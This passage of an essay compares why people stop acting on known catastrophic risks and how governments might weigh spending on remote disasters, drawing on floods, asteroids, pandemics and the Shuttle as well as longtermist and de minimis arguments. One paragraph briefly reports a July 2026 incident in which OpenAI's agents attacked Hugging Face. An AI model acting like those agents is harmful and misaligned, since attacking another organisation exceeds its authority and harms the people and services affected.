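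In their simplest model, the average release lowered either the annual growth investors expected, by about 0.05 percentage points, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by about 0.1 points. The second explanation is hard to believe on its own. Thirty such reductions add up to about 3 points, so unless other news kept raising the probability between releases, investors must have started with at least a 3% annual chance of extinction or limitless wealth. They would also have had to judge both outcomes less likely each time AI improved faster than expected.

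Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including Maresca's and the possibility that AI makes government debt safer by improving public finances. They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously. That seems fair if the result holds up, because government bonds have no direct connection with AI companies. But the result is not evidence that investors are becoming more afraid of extinction.

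Expectations of rapid growth were not clearly reflected in the bond market by 2026 either. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's forecasts were not yet showing up in interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve officials have debated how AI might affect rates, so interest in the subject now extends beyond a few enthusiasts.

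### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused some of its training and shelved the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. These events give the public something recent to remember, as a flood does for homeowners. They do not measure the probability of extinction, because an attack on one company is very different from the death of everyone.

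A pause in training is better evidence of concern than a signature, because it delays products that bring in money. But it doesn't show what the company is concerned about. A company might pause to prevent another break-in, avoid a lawsuit or reassure customers, all of which would be good reasons even if extinction were impossible.

To find out whether the incidents revived public concern about extinction, pollsters would need to ask similar samples the same question before and after July, and then keep asking it. Agreement with the 2023 statement would be a poor measure because 70% of voters already agreed with it, which leaves limited room for an increase. The share of people who name AI unprompted, or who would change their vote over it, could rise much further. An increase within a few months would still be weak evidence of a lasting revival, since it might fade as the rise in insurance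 sales does after a flood.

A similar test should apply to governments. Measures announced soon after an incident may be as short-lived as emergency funding for pandemics. A permanent agency with its own experts and the power to stop a release over a company's objections would be much stronger evidence that the risk had become a delegated one. A company that pauses its own training can decide when to resume, just as NASA could waive its own restriction on Shuttle launches.

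## When a known risk stops shaping behaviour: the cases compared

The hazards differ in several ways at once, so no single case can show why people stop acting on a known risk. Large asteroid impacts are rare, nobody alive has suffered one, and specialists watch for them. Any of these facts might explain why most people ignore asteroids. Comparing cases helps to choose between explanations, because an explanation is less plausible if people also ignore hazards it doesn't apply to.

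| Hazard | Yearly chance, and how well known | Recent harm | Can one person act? | Who is responsible | Who gains from the risky activity | What faded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood in a high-risk US area | About 1% per home; fairly well known | Common nationally, rare for any one home | Yes, by insuring | Federal insurance programme | People who build and live there | Insurance purchases |
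| Asteroid of 140 m or more | 0.009% or less; well known | None on record | No | NASA, ESA and their partners | Nobody | Little; spending rose |
| Giant volcanic eruption | 0.16%; roughly known | 1815 | Hardly | Nobody with adequate means | Nobody | Little worry or spending to lose |
| Nuclear war | Unknown | None since 1945 | Hardly | Governments that own the weapons | The same governments, if deterrence works | Worry, between crises |
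| Pandemic like that of 1918 | 0.3–1.9%; roughly known | COVID-19 | Partly | Health agencies | Mostly nobody | Spending |
| Loss of a Space Shuttle | 1 in 68 per flight, in hindsight; disputed at the time | Burnt seals, but no loss before 1986 | Managers could | NASA | NASA and its contractors | Managers' alarm |
| Collider disaster | Perhaps zero; only upper bounds | None | No | The laboratories | Physicists | Probably public alarm |
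| Extinction from AI | Unknown | None; lesser incidents in 2026 | Hardly | Mostly the companies | Companies and users | No clear fall; other AI harms worried people more |

The probabilities are not strictly comparable, since one is for a single home and another for a single flight. Even when a risk's probability is well known, its harm may not be. Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid detection* describes impact risk as well understood compared with climate change or nuclear war, but GCRI's *Uncertain Human Consequences in Asteroid Risk Analysis and the Global Catastrophe Threshold* argues that nobody knows how well people would cope after a large impact.

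Hindsight also distorts the comparison. The Shuttle's seals are famous because they failed, and hardly anyone studies worn parts that never did. Yudkowsky describes an experiment about a city that hadn't hired anyone to watch a drawbridge, which later became blocked and caused a flood. Of the people who knew only what the city knew beforehand, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. Of those who also knew that the flood happened, 57% called the city negligent, and telling them to avoid hindsight made no difference. The cases can help show when people ignore a risk, but they probably make ignoring it look more careless than it was.

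### Rarity and quiet years

Low annual probability, the most obvious reason to ignore a hazard, fits the case of asteroids but explains the neglect of pandemics poorly. A pandemic like that of 1918 is far more likely than the impact of a 140 m asteroid, yet American funding for pandemic preparedness dwindled while asteroid spending grew. Probability also cannot explain the alarm over colliders, where the danger was probably zero.

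Sandman suggests that people overestimate disasters that are unlikely but easy to imagine, and treat barely possible ones as impossible. If so, a pandemic that would kill millions might worry people more than one that would kill billions. The collider also fits this account poorly, because people worried about it even though a strangelet destroying the Earth is far from anything they have experienced. Laboratory experiments support a threshold of concern for individual insurance buyers, but across these hazards probability poorly predicts what people ignore.

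The absence of recent harm is a much better supported explanation. Flood insurance sales rise after a flood and fall back over nine years, people in experiments take more risks after a run of good results, and most pandemic funding came after scares. Even so, recent harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for action. Asteroid spending grew although no asteroid had killed anyone, and Congress declined to provide most of the $65 billion proposed for pandemics after COVID-19 had killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. Repeated minor damage to the Shuttle made managers less worried.

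Protection against a risk can make people careless about it. Yudkowsky cites 1978 research on dams and levees, which make floods rarer and so lead people to take fewer precautions. Suppose a river floods a town every five years and does $10 million of damage each time, an average of $2 million a year. The town builds a levee that stops all but one flood in fifty years, then puts up houses behind it. If that one flood does $200 million of damage, the average has doubled to $4 million a year, even though nearly every resident has been safer than before. The research found that average yearly damage also increased in real floodplains.

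### Whether concern follows the danger

If people respond mostly to recent events, their concern may stop matching the size of the problem. In *Dynamic processes in risk perception*, Loewenstein and Mather (1990) tested this by comparing public concern about nine social problems over time with measures of each problem's severity. They also examined what psychological processes connected the two, and why concern tracked severity accurately for some problems but not others.

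*More than a panic*, a thesis on American opinion, found a similar contrast. The importance people gave to unemployment between 1970 and 2007 followed the unemployment rate, but the importance they gave to drugs between 1975 and 2006 followed news stories and drug arrests, not the number of people using drugs. One likely reason is that people notice unemployment among their relatives and neighbours, whereas most learn about drug use from the news. However, arrests and news coverage may also respond to public concern, so the thesis can't show which came first.

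Most of the catastrophes in the table resemble drugs more than unemployment, because hardly anyone can see for themselves whether the danger is growing. Fear of nuclear war, for example, followed news of confrontations rather than the number of warheads.

People may also get used to a steady level of danger and notice only changes in it. This would explain how Americans could live calmly for decades with thousands of nuclear weapons pointed at them. It would not explain why people rush to buy flood insurance after a flood, when the danger is the same as before. They seem to be responding to a change in what they have seen.

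### False alarms, helplessness and trust

Among the proposed conditions, repeated false alarms have the weakest support. Tornado deaths are higher where more warnings are false, but a false alarm in 1996 did not deter South Carolinians from evacuating for the next hurricane. None of the hazards in the table clearly lost public attention because of false alarms. After astronomers ruled out an Earth impact by the asteroid 2024 YR4, as they will for most such asteroids, funding for the search continued.

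A high rate of false alarms can also be a sign of a good warning system. In *Book Reviews*, Wiener (2005) discusses books on catastrophe by the judge Richard Posner, who worries that false alarms make the public complacent, and the biologist Jared Diamond, who argues that a system sensitive enough to catch real disasters must sometimes be wrong. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $200 million loss, it is worth taking when the chance of disaster is above 0.5%. A town could then take the precaution for 150 false alarms for every real one and still save money.

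Helplessness fits the case of nuclear war, where most people saw nothing useful they could do. It does not fit floods, because many homeowners could have bought subsidised insurance but did not. Those who did not know about the insurance were helpless in a sense, but telling them about it would easily fix that. Sandman thinks some people who feel helpless sensibly decide not to worry about what they cannot change, while others find the worry unbearable and deny the danger. In his view, telling the second group how serious the risk is only strengthens their denial. He also points out that drivers feel responsible for not crashing, while hardly anyone feels personally responsible for preventing a pandemic. These are a consultant's observations, and denial is as hard to test as psychic numbing.

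Trusted delegation seems to explain why people can safely ignore asteroids, but it may not be the reason they do. The public pays just as little attention to giant eruptions, which no organisation monitors adequately. Trust in deterrence also doesn't explain why most Americans stay calm about nuclear weapons. Asteroids are the only clear case of successful delegation in the table, and even in that case nobody has shown that people would worry more if NASA stopped looking.

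How much attention specialists get for a hazard doesn't depend only on its size. Researchers quoted in Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes* judged the climate threat more than a thousand times greater than the asteroid threat, but wrote that the asteroid community had explained its worst cases to policymakers and the public much better than climate scientists had.

Asteroids may also be easier to act on because nobody profits from them. Sandman argues that people who value an activity tend to play down its risks. He saw something similar while campaigning for the nuclear freeze in the 1980s, when many people agreed that the arms race was dangerous but feared Soviet domination more. NASA's wish to keep launching the Shuttle fits this explanation too. But nobody gains from volcanic eruptions, and people ignore them anyway. So people can neglect a risk even when nobody benefits from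 it, though a benefit gives someone a reason to resist precautions.

### Competing worries

People might also stop acting on one danger because another has taken its place. The psychologist Elke Weber is the main source for the idea of a "finite pool of worry", which holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one threat leaves less for the rest. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), Weber argued that feelings shape people's response to risk at least as much as analysis does. If so, a threat that no longer provokes any feeling may stop influencing behaviour even when people still accept the facts.

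The early evidence came largely from recessions. As *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023) recounts, Kahn and Kotchen found in 2011 that Americans in areas with higher unemployment were less likely to believe in global warming or to support policies against it. COVID-19 gave researchers a stronger test because it introduced a major new worry within weeks.

For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Because the same people answered both times, a change in the sample can't explain any difference in the results. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", it fell by 0.1 points on a five-point scale. After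 three months of lockdown, 55% said climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33% said COVID-19 was.

Public discussion changed far more. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020), in *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, found the same split in six metropolitan areas in the United States, Italy and China. Attention to climate change and terrorism fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but worry about them did not. People who worried more about COVID-19 were also more likely to support climate policies. Weber, the person best known for the original idea, helped produce this evidence against it.

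The two studies cast doubt on the idea that people have a limited pool of worry, at least for climate change, which had been in the news for decades. A newer concern might be easier to displace. Evensen and colleagues also measured beliefs about seriousness more than feelings, and they note that climate protests and Australian wildfires between the two surveys may have offset the effect of the pandemic. Recessions may affect concern differently from the pandemic, because they make climate policy harder to afford as well as giving people something else to worry about.

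The idea that people have limited attention has better support, and it could explain how a risk becomes a background concern without people worrying less about it. Someone might tell a pollster in both 2019 and 2020 that climate change is very serious, yet think about it half as often in 2020 and never write to a politician. Neither study measured whether people did less about climate change, so the link between less attention and less action is still a guess. Nuclear war in 2022 fits this explanation, since more Americans said they were concerned about a Russian attack, but most named something else as the country's main problem. The Shuttle case doesn't fit, because engineers and managers studied the seals constantly.

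### When people see the cost

Downs (1972) proposed in *Up and Down with Ecology* that public interest in many domestic problems passes through five stages, which he called the issue-attention cycle. At first only experts and interest groups are alarmed, although conditions are usually at their worst then. A dramatic event alarms the public and makes people enthusiastic about solving the problem. They then realise how much a solution would cost, their interest gradually declines, and the problem ends up with little attention apart from occasional revivals.

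In Downs's third stage, concern can fade because people decide that preventing another disaster costs too much, even if they remember the last one well. This fits the fate of the $65 billion pandemic plan better than forgetting does, since Congress was considering the plan during the pandemic. Downs's order of events fits asteroid spending poorly, because that spending rose for years without public alarm to prompt it and continued despite the cost of a space telescope.

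The cycle is also hard to prove wrong. Downs allowed the stages to vary in length and said only that they "almost always" come in this order, so nearly any rise and fall in attention can count as an example. The cycle describes what happened to several of these hazards but does not predict when interest will fade.

### Disasters too rare to learn from

Jonathan Wiener, the law professor who reviewed Posner and Diamond, calls the neglect of the rarest catastrophes the "tragedy of the uncommons". In the "tragedy of the commons", people exhaust a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains from taking more. That damage is gradual, with catches shrinking and prices rising, so people have time to agree on limits, and Wiener notes that they have often done so. Rare catastrophes may instead arrive without a worsening trend and leave no second chance.

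He developed the idea in a 2016 article and in a lecture summarised in CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. He gives three causes of neglect:

- Unavailability: people cannot recall an example, so the danger does not come to mind.
- Mass numbing: people's sympathy does not grow in proportion to the number of victims.
- Underdeterrence: those who cause a catastrophe have little reason to fear punishment if no court or electorate would be left to punish them.

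The experiments on learning from experience support unavailability well. Mass numbing is less certain for these hazards, since vague descriptions of nuclear war may reflect only inexperience. Underdeterrence follows logically for a disaster that kills everyone, but it can't explain the neglect of smaller ones. NASA's managers, for example, knew they would survive a Shuttle accident and have to answer for it.

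Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, the reverse of the usual pattern for familiar hazards. Volcanologists fit this expectation, but the collider debate does not, because the public was much more alarmed than most physicists. The asteroid case shows that the tragedy is avoidable, as governments now pay for protection against an impact nobody has lived through. But they funded the search partly because it was useful for other space projects, and work on few other rare hazards has a similar side benefit.

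### What revives concern

Disasters revive concern most reliably, even among people who don't suffer them. Flood insurance sales also rose in unflooded towns where people had seen a flood on local television. Frightening news is less reliable. In the British survey, people who had heard about melting glaciers, storms or climate protests were no more likely than others to have changed their view of how serious climate change was. *The Day After* drew attention to nuclear war for only weeks.

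Sandman finds it easier to connect a new hazard to a fear people already have than to revive interest in a familiar one. Pregnant women quickly worried about the Zika virus because most of them already worried about birth defects. He says that getting people to act on a familiar danger that doesn't upset them usually takes about a generation, as it did with seat belts, hard hats and smoke alarms.

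Governments therefore have little time to turn alarm into lasting measures. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested Downs's idea against the record of government reorganisations and found that most happened at or just after the peak of public concern. The timing doesn't show that the new bodies worked. American flood insurance is a more encouraging example. Congress tied it to mortgages the year after the Rapid City flood, and the number of policies grew even though voluntary demand stayed weak.

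## How much priority a remote catastrophe deserves

A government that acts while the public is still alarmed has to decide which risks to spend money on. A smaller risk is sometimes a better choice than the largest one, because it may have a cheap remedy that hasn't been funded, while there may be little left to do about the largest.

### What the next dollar buys

Expected loss measures the size of a risk. The value of spending more on it depends on how much of that loss the extra money would prevent:

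good done per dollar = (reduction in probability × harm) ÷ cost.

Economists call this marginal value. Suppose a government has $100 million to spare this year and faces two invented hazards.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance each year | 1% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 100 million | 10 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Current spending | $20 billion a year | Almost nothing |
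| Cut in this year's chance from another $100 million | 0.0001 percentage points | 0.01 percentage points |
| Expected deaths prevented | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cost per death prevented | $1 million | $100,000 |

Hazard A is a hundred times larger, but the extra money would prevent ten times as many deaths if spent on hazard B, because the government has already bought the best protection against A and hardly any against B. It shouldn't move its existing $20 billion from A to B, though, since that money may be keeping the chance of A down to 1%.

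Extra spending on one hazard usually achieves less and less, partly because measures overlap. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, give an invented example in which there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is therefore 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and an early-warning network would halve the chance that an outbreak ends in catastrophe. Whichever measure the government funds first removes half a percentage point of risk, but the other then removes only a quarter of a point.

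For some projects, though, the last payment achieves more than all the earlier ones. An unfinished space telescope, for example, finds no asteroids. Neglect also doesn't guarantee that new spending would do much good, since people may be spending nothing on a hazard because nothing would help. But it is a reason to look for cheap measures, such as seismometers near dangerous volcanoes.

A government therefore learns very little about how much to spend on a risk from knowing that it is a background concern. If the risk is delegated, the responsible body may already have funded every worthwhile measure, or it may need only a little more money to achieve something valuable. If the risk is neglected, the first few million dollars may do a great deal of good.

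### An ordinary cost-benefit test

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide whether a road barrier or a pollution limit is worth its cost. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

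Shulman and Thornley apply this method to catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 5% for a full-scale nuclear war, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 10% for AI. Together these give a 17% chance of at least one such catastrophe, or about 1.85% in a decade. They propose a package of measures, including vaccines, laboratory safety, arms control and AI safety research, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points.

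With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine. For 330 million Americans, the package would therefore prevent

330,000,000 × 5/9 × 0.001 ≈ 183,000 expected deaths.

Shulman and Thornley round this down to 181,500, which is worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Standard practice gives later benefits less weight than immediate ones, so they discount the total at 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. That is well above the cost, and about four-fifths of it would go to Americans already alive.

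Most of these assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think it more realistic that the package would cut the risk by 0.5 points. With that reduction, their main figure for the value of a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be 20 times the cost.

The size of the risk reduction matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many possible worlds consistent with what we know, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, only 3% of the decade's risk. But if Ord's estimates were ten times too high, it would have to remove a third of the risk to break even.

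A package can also pass the test even if some of its parts would fail on their own. Pandemic measures make up more than 90% of the costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, so a good return on the cheaper nuclear and AI measures could hide a poor return on some of the rest.

For pandemics, however, they have a better argument, which doesn't depend on guessing the chance of something that has never happened. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, a chance of roughly 1% a year. Cutting that to 0.8% would be worth

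$16 trillion × 0.002 = $32 billion a year,

which is more than the pandemic measures would cost. Someone still has to judge whether the measures would prevent one such pandemic in five, but that is easier to argue about than the probability of a catastrophe without precedent.

The price of a life is less reliable than it seems. In the electric shock experiment, people offered only slightly more to avoid a far larger risk. Suppose people who would pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying would pay only $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,800 chance, roughly the reduction in risk that the package offers each American. Americans would then pay $330 billion in total, less than the package might cost. US agencies avoid some of this problem by relying mainly on the extra pay that people get for dangerous jobs. But those workers chose their jobs and faced small risks to themselves, not a disaster that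 would kill most of the people they knew.

### Why voters don't ask for it, and where it should stop

Even if the package is good value, nobody has much reason to campaign for it. It would cost about $1,200 per American over ten years and bring each of them a benefit worth almost $2,000. But someone who paid $1,200 alone would get almost nothing, because the benefit depends on everyone else paying too. Shulman and Thornley point out that politicians have little incentive to campaign for the package either.

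Countries face the same difficulty. A measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 points would fail the test for the United States alone, but it could pass for a group of countries that shared the cost.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments should not spend without limit on preventing extinction. A government that treated the loss of all future generations as an overwhelming harm might cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would soon remove it. They would let governments spend more than the ordinary test allows, but only as much more as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of others. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government would have $1.65 billion a year for refuges where survivors could start rebuilding after a catastrophe.

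### Counting people who are not yet born

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives people in the distant future very little weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life saved a century from now counts for about 1/19 of a life saved today. At 7% it counts for about 1/870.

Longtermists, who think that improving the distant future should be a leading priority, object that a person's life doesn't matter less because it comes later. Without discounting, the numbers become enormous. Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years. With lifetimes of 100 years, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save

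10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million expected lives.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) disputes both this estimate and Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that early asteroid searches cost 14 cents per expected life saved.

Many people don't see it as a loss if future people never exist, but their answers depend on how the question is asked. In a survey cited by Shulman and Thornley, 23% of respondents thought human extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed almost everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that life in the future would be much better than today.

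Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, but criticises the arithmetic. To last Bostrom's billion years, humanity has to survive ten million centuries. Even a 1 in 100 million chance of doing so requires the risk of extinction to stay at about 2 in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, so Bostrom's seemingly tiny cut in risk would require a world about a hundred thousand times safer than they think this one is.

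### Why a high risk can make prevention worth less

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses a simple model to show what goes wrong. Suppose each century of human life is equally valuable and the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. The expected future is then

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4 centuries.

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, eliminating only this century's risk raises the expected future from 4 centuries to 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5 centuries. If the risk is 2% per century, the expected future rises from 49 centuries to 50, so the gain is one century in both cases. On this model, saving humanity from extinction now is worth a great deal, but it isn't worth billions of years, because something else will probably kill everyone later.

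Thorstad's rework of a well-known study shows how much assumptions about extinction risk can change the estimated cost of saving a year of life. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1% of its level. They assumed that, without such an extinction, Earth would have a population of 10 billion for a million years. Under one of their models, the cost was $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If the total risk of extinction from all causes is 20% a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If, in addition, the money reduces the biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. Good global health charities can add a year of life for about $100.

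Thorstad adds that the future population may be far smaller than longtermists assume. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries, and by one projection of current trends, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Trends over centuries are hard to predict, but there is no obvious reason to assume that people will always fill the available space.

The results are very different if humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period and the risk will soon fall. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

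| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far or so soon. He says people who fear new technology have to explain why even newer technology would make humanity safer, and he thinks claims that growing wisdom will reduce the risk lack detail.

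Thorstad's critics don't need to be confident that he is wrong, because even an unlikely future can dominate the calculation if it holds enough people. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a blog post, cites an estimate that the future could hold 10⁵² people, but far smaller numbers are enough. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that the risk stays high for two centuries and then falls to 0.01% per century. That possibility alone makes cutting this century's risk by a tenth worth 1.6 centuries, 16 times what it is worth if the risk never falls.

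None of this affects the ordinary case for preventing catastrophes, since Shulman and Thornley's calculation counts only the deaths of people alive at the time. Thorstad's figures leave out the smaller pandemics that biosecurity would also prevent. He objects to the claim that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly more important than anything else, and his dispute with his critics is largely about how much weight to give small chances of vast futures.

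### Permission to ignore small probabilities

Under a de minimis rule, decision-makers are entitled to disregard probabilities below a fixed level. The threshold of concern, by contrast, describes how people behave. The philosopher Martin Smith notes in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* that people often ignore small risks in daily life, but that attempts to build this practice into decision theory have run into serious difficulties.

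According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people ignore very small probabilities, as a way to solve a puzzle about a coin game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected winnings (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, 1/8 × $8), so the total is infinite. Someone who cared only about expected winnings would give up everything they owned to play, although half of all players win just $2. If players ignore probabilities below one in a million, only games of up to 19 tosses count, and playing is worth $19.

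Bradley Monton defends a similar rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He argues that people who always choose the highest expected value will in some situations almost certainly end up poor and near death for no good reason. A rule like this would also spare governments from studying every disaster anyone can imagine.

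But people can make almost any risk look negligible by dividing it up. Kunreuther and colleagues cite a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious accident on each car trip, which adds up to about one in three over 50 years of driving. A driver who ignored chances below 1 in 10,000 would never wear a seat belt. Officials could divide a risk by cause in the same way. If the chance of a terrible pandemic is 1 in 1,000 a year, spread evenly across 2,000 viruses, each virus has a 1 in 2 million chance of causing one that year. A government that ignored any risk below one in a million could then ignore every one of those viruses.

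Dividing the remedy among taxpayers causes the same problem. One taxpayer's share of Shulman and Thornley's package lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 3 in a trillion. If everyone could ignore benefits that unlikely, nobody would have a reason to pay, even if the whole package were well worth its cost.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, also points out that once people exclude a possibility, they stop caring how improbable it is or how bad the outcome would be. A laboratory that ignored every risk below some threshold would have no reason to make an experiment safer once its risk was that low, even if the improvement cost almost nothing.

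### Attempts to repair the rule

Beckstead and Thomas (2020) describe a better version, tail discounting, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Decision-makers rank all the outcomes of a choice from worst to best and ignore the extremes at each end, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. The 2,000 viruses would then count together, because the rule considers the chance of any outcome that bad. Under this rule, the driver could still go without a seat belt by treating each trip as a separate choice.

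Tail discounting also implies that a chance of helping 10⁸⁰ people, if its probability is just below the threshold, is never better than a chance of helping one person whose probability is just above it. Beckstead and Thomas find this hard to believe wherever the threshold lies.

Pruss (2022) would trim extreme outcomes instead of ignoring them. Suppose the threshold is 10 million deaths. Any worse disaster, including human extinction, then counts as if it killed 10 million people, so a 1 in 10 million chance of killing all 8 billion people adds one expected death instead of 800.

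Smith prefers to decide which risks people may ignore by roughly how abnormal the event would be, rather than by its probability. Cibinel (2023) is more pessimistic about rules based on probability. He argues that any precise version will either still favour absurd long shots or lead to circular preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Pascal's mugging

Rejecting every rule of this kind has its own cost, as a story by Bostrom illustrates. In the version retold by Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, a stranger in a dark alley tells Pascal that he has magical powers and offers him 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal can't be completely certain that the man is lying. If he thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the offer is genuine, his expected gain is

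10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 1,000 days of happy life,

which is worth more than a wallet. If Pascal is more sceptical, the stranger can simply promise more.

Hiller and Hasan reply in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* that Pascal should also consider rewards nobody has mentioned. He might be just as likely to receive a fortune for keeping his wallet, so the two possibilities cancel out. Russell has a friend advise Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates, and examines how far this would help Pascal plan against future muggings.

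The cancelling argument doesn't work against asteroid searches. Astronomers have good evidence that large asteroids hit Earth, and no evidence that looking for them causes impacts. The argument may be stronger against research on deflecting asteroids. Thorstad reports Ord's worry that people could use deflection technology to send an asteroid towards Earth, and that this is more likely than an impact the technology would prevent.

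How we should treat a small probability therefore depends on where it comes from. A chance of one in a hundred million based on counts of asteroids can justify a budget, but a chance of one in a quadrillion that someone made up on the spot can't, because a rival could just as easily make up a larger one.

### Difficulties on both sides

Even a reliable estimate of a tiny probability can lead to uncomfortable choices. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* describes a donor who can either save a thousand lives from malaria with certainty or fund research with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but its expected value is a billion lives, a million times that of the malaria charity.

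Beckstead and Thomas show why it is hard to find a sensible place to stop accepting lower odds for larger rewards. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then a 99.8% chance of a hundred, and so on. Each exchange seems worth making because it multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the probability by only a thousandth of its value. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another day.

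Anyone who wants to avoid this result has to refuse an exchange that looks excellent, or deny that if each ticket is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first. One could justify refusing by saying that the value of an outcome has an upper limit. But if 10 billion years of happy life is close to that limit, then it would be worth giving up a vastly longer life if a coin lands heads to avoid one extra hour of misery if it lands tails.

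In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that over a long series of decisions, nearly everyone would prefer a policy of always choosing the highest expected value, because good and bad luck tend to even out. This argument works well for a transport department that approves thousands of road improvements. It helps much less with Barrett's research project, because a thousand such projects together would still have only one chance in 10¹⁵ of producing anything.

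In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson finds a different problem for people who want to count all future lives equally and add up their value. He argues that under those assumptions, expected value theory can't rank any of the choices people actually face, or even imply that an option is as good as an identical one. He thinks this is absurd, and considers whether a theory that accounts for attitudes to risk could avoid it.

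Most of the hazards in this comparison are nowhere near such extremes. Severe pandemics and giant eruptions each have a yearly chance above 1 in 1,000, and nuclear war may too. No sensible de minimis rule would exclude them. The puzzles matter for 10 km asteroids, particle colliders, and arguments that rest on a slight chance of an immense future. For colliders, Kent's strictest limits are far below one in a trillion.

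### Monitoring, triggers and reviews

Governments can take some useful steps without settling these disputes. For example, they can pay for monitoring, which may show that a danger is larger or smaller than people feared. But monitoring is only valuable if someone can use the results. Suppose a warning system costs $10 million a year, and a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. If acting on a warning would avoid a fifth of the damage, and officials always acted, the system would prevent an expected $20 million of damage a year. If they acted on fewer than half of the warnings, it would cost more than it saved.

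Monitoring can also be expensive. According to an estimate that Shulman and Thornley use, a network to look for new germs in American waterways and sewage would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. A government might do better to start with a few large cities and see what the network finds.

Officials should also decide in advance what they will do when a measurement passes a certain level, as astronomers have with their 1% rule. Kunreuther and colleagues note that people facing a hard choice with no obvious answer often do nothing, and that changing the default can greatly change which insurance they prefer. An agreed trigger makes action the default, so officials have to justify not acting.

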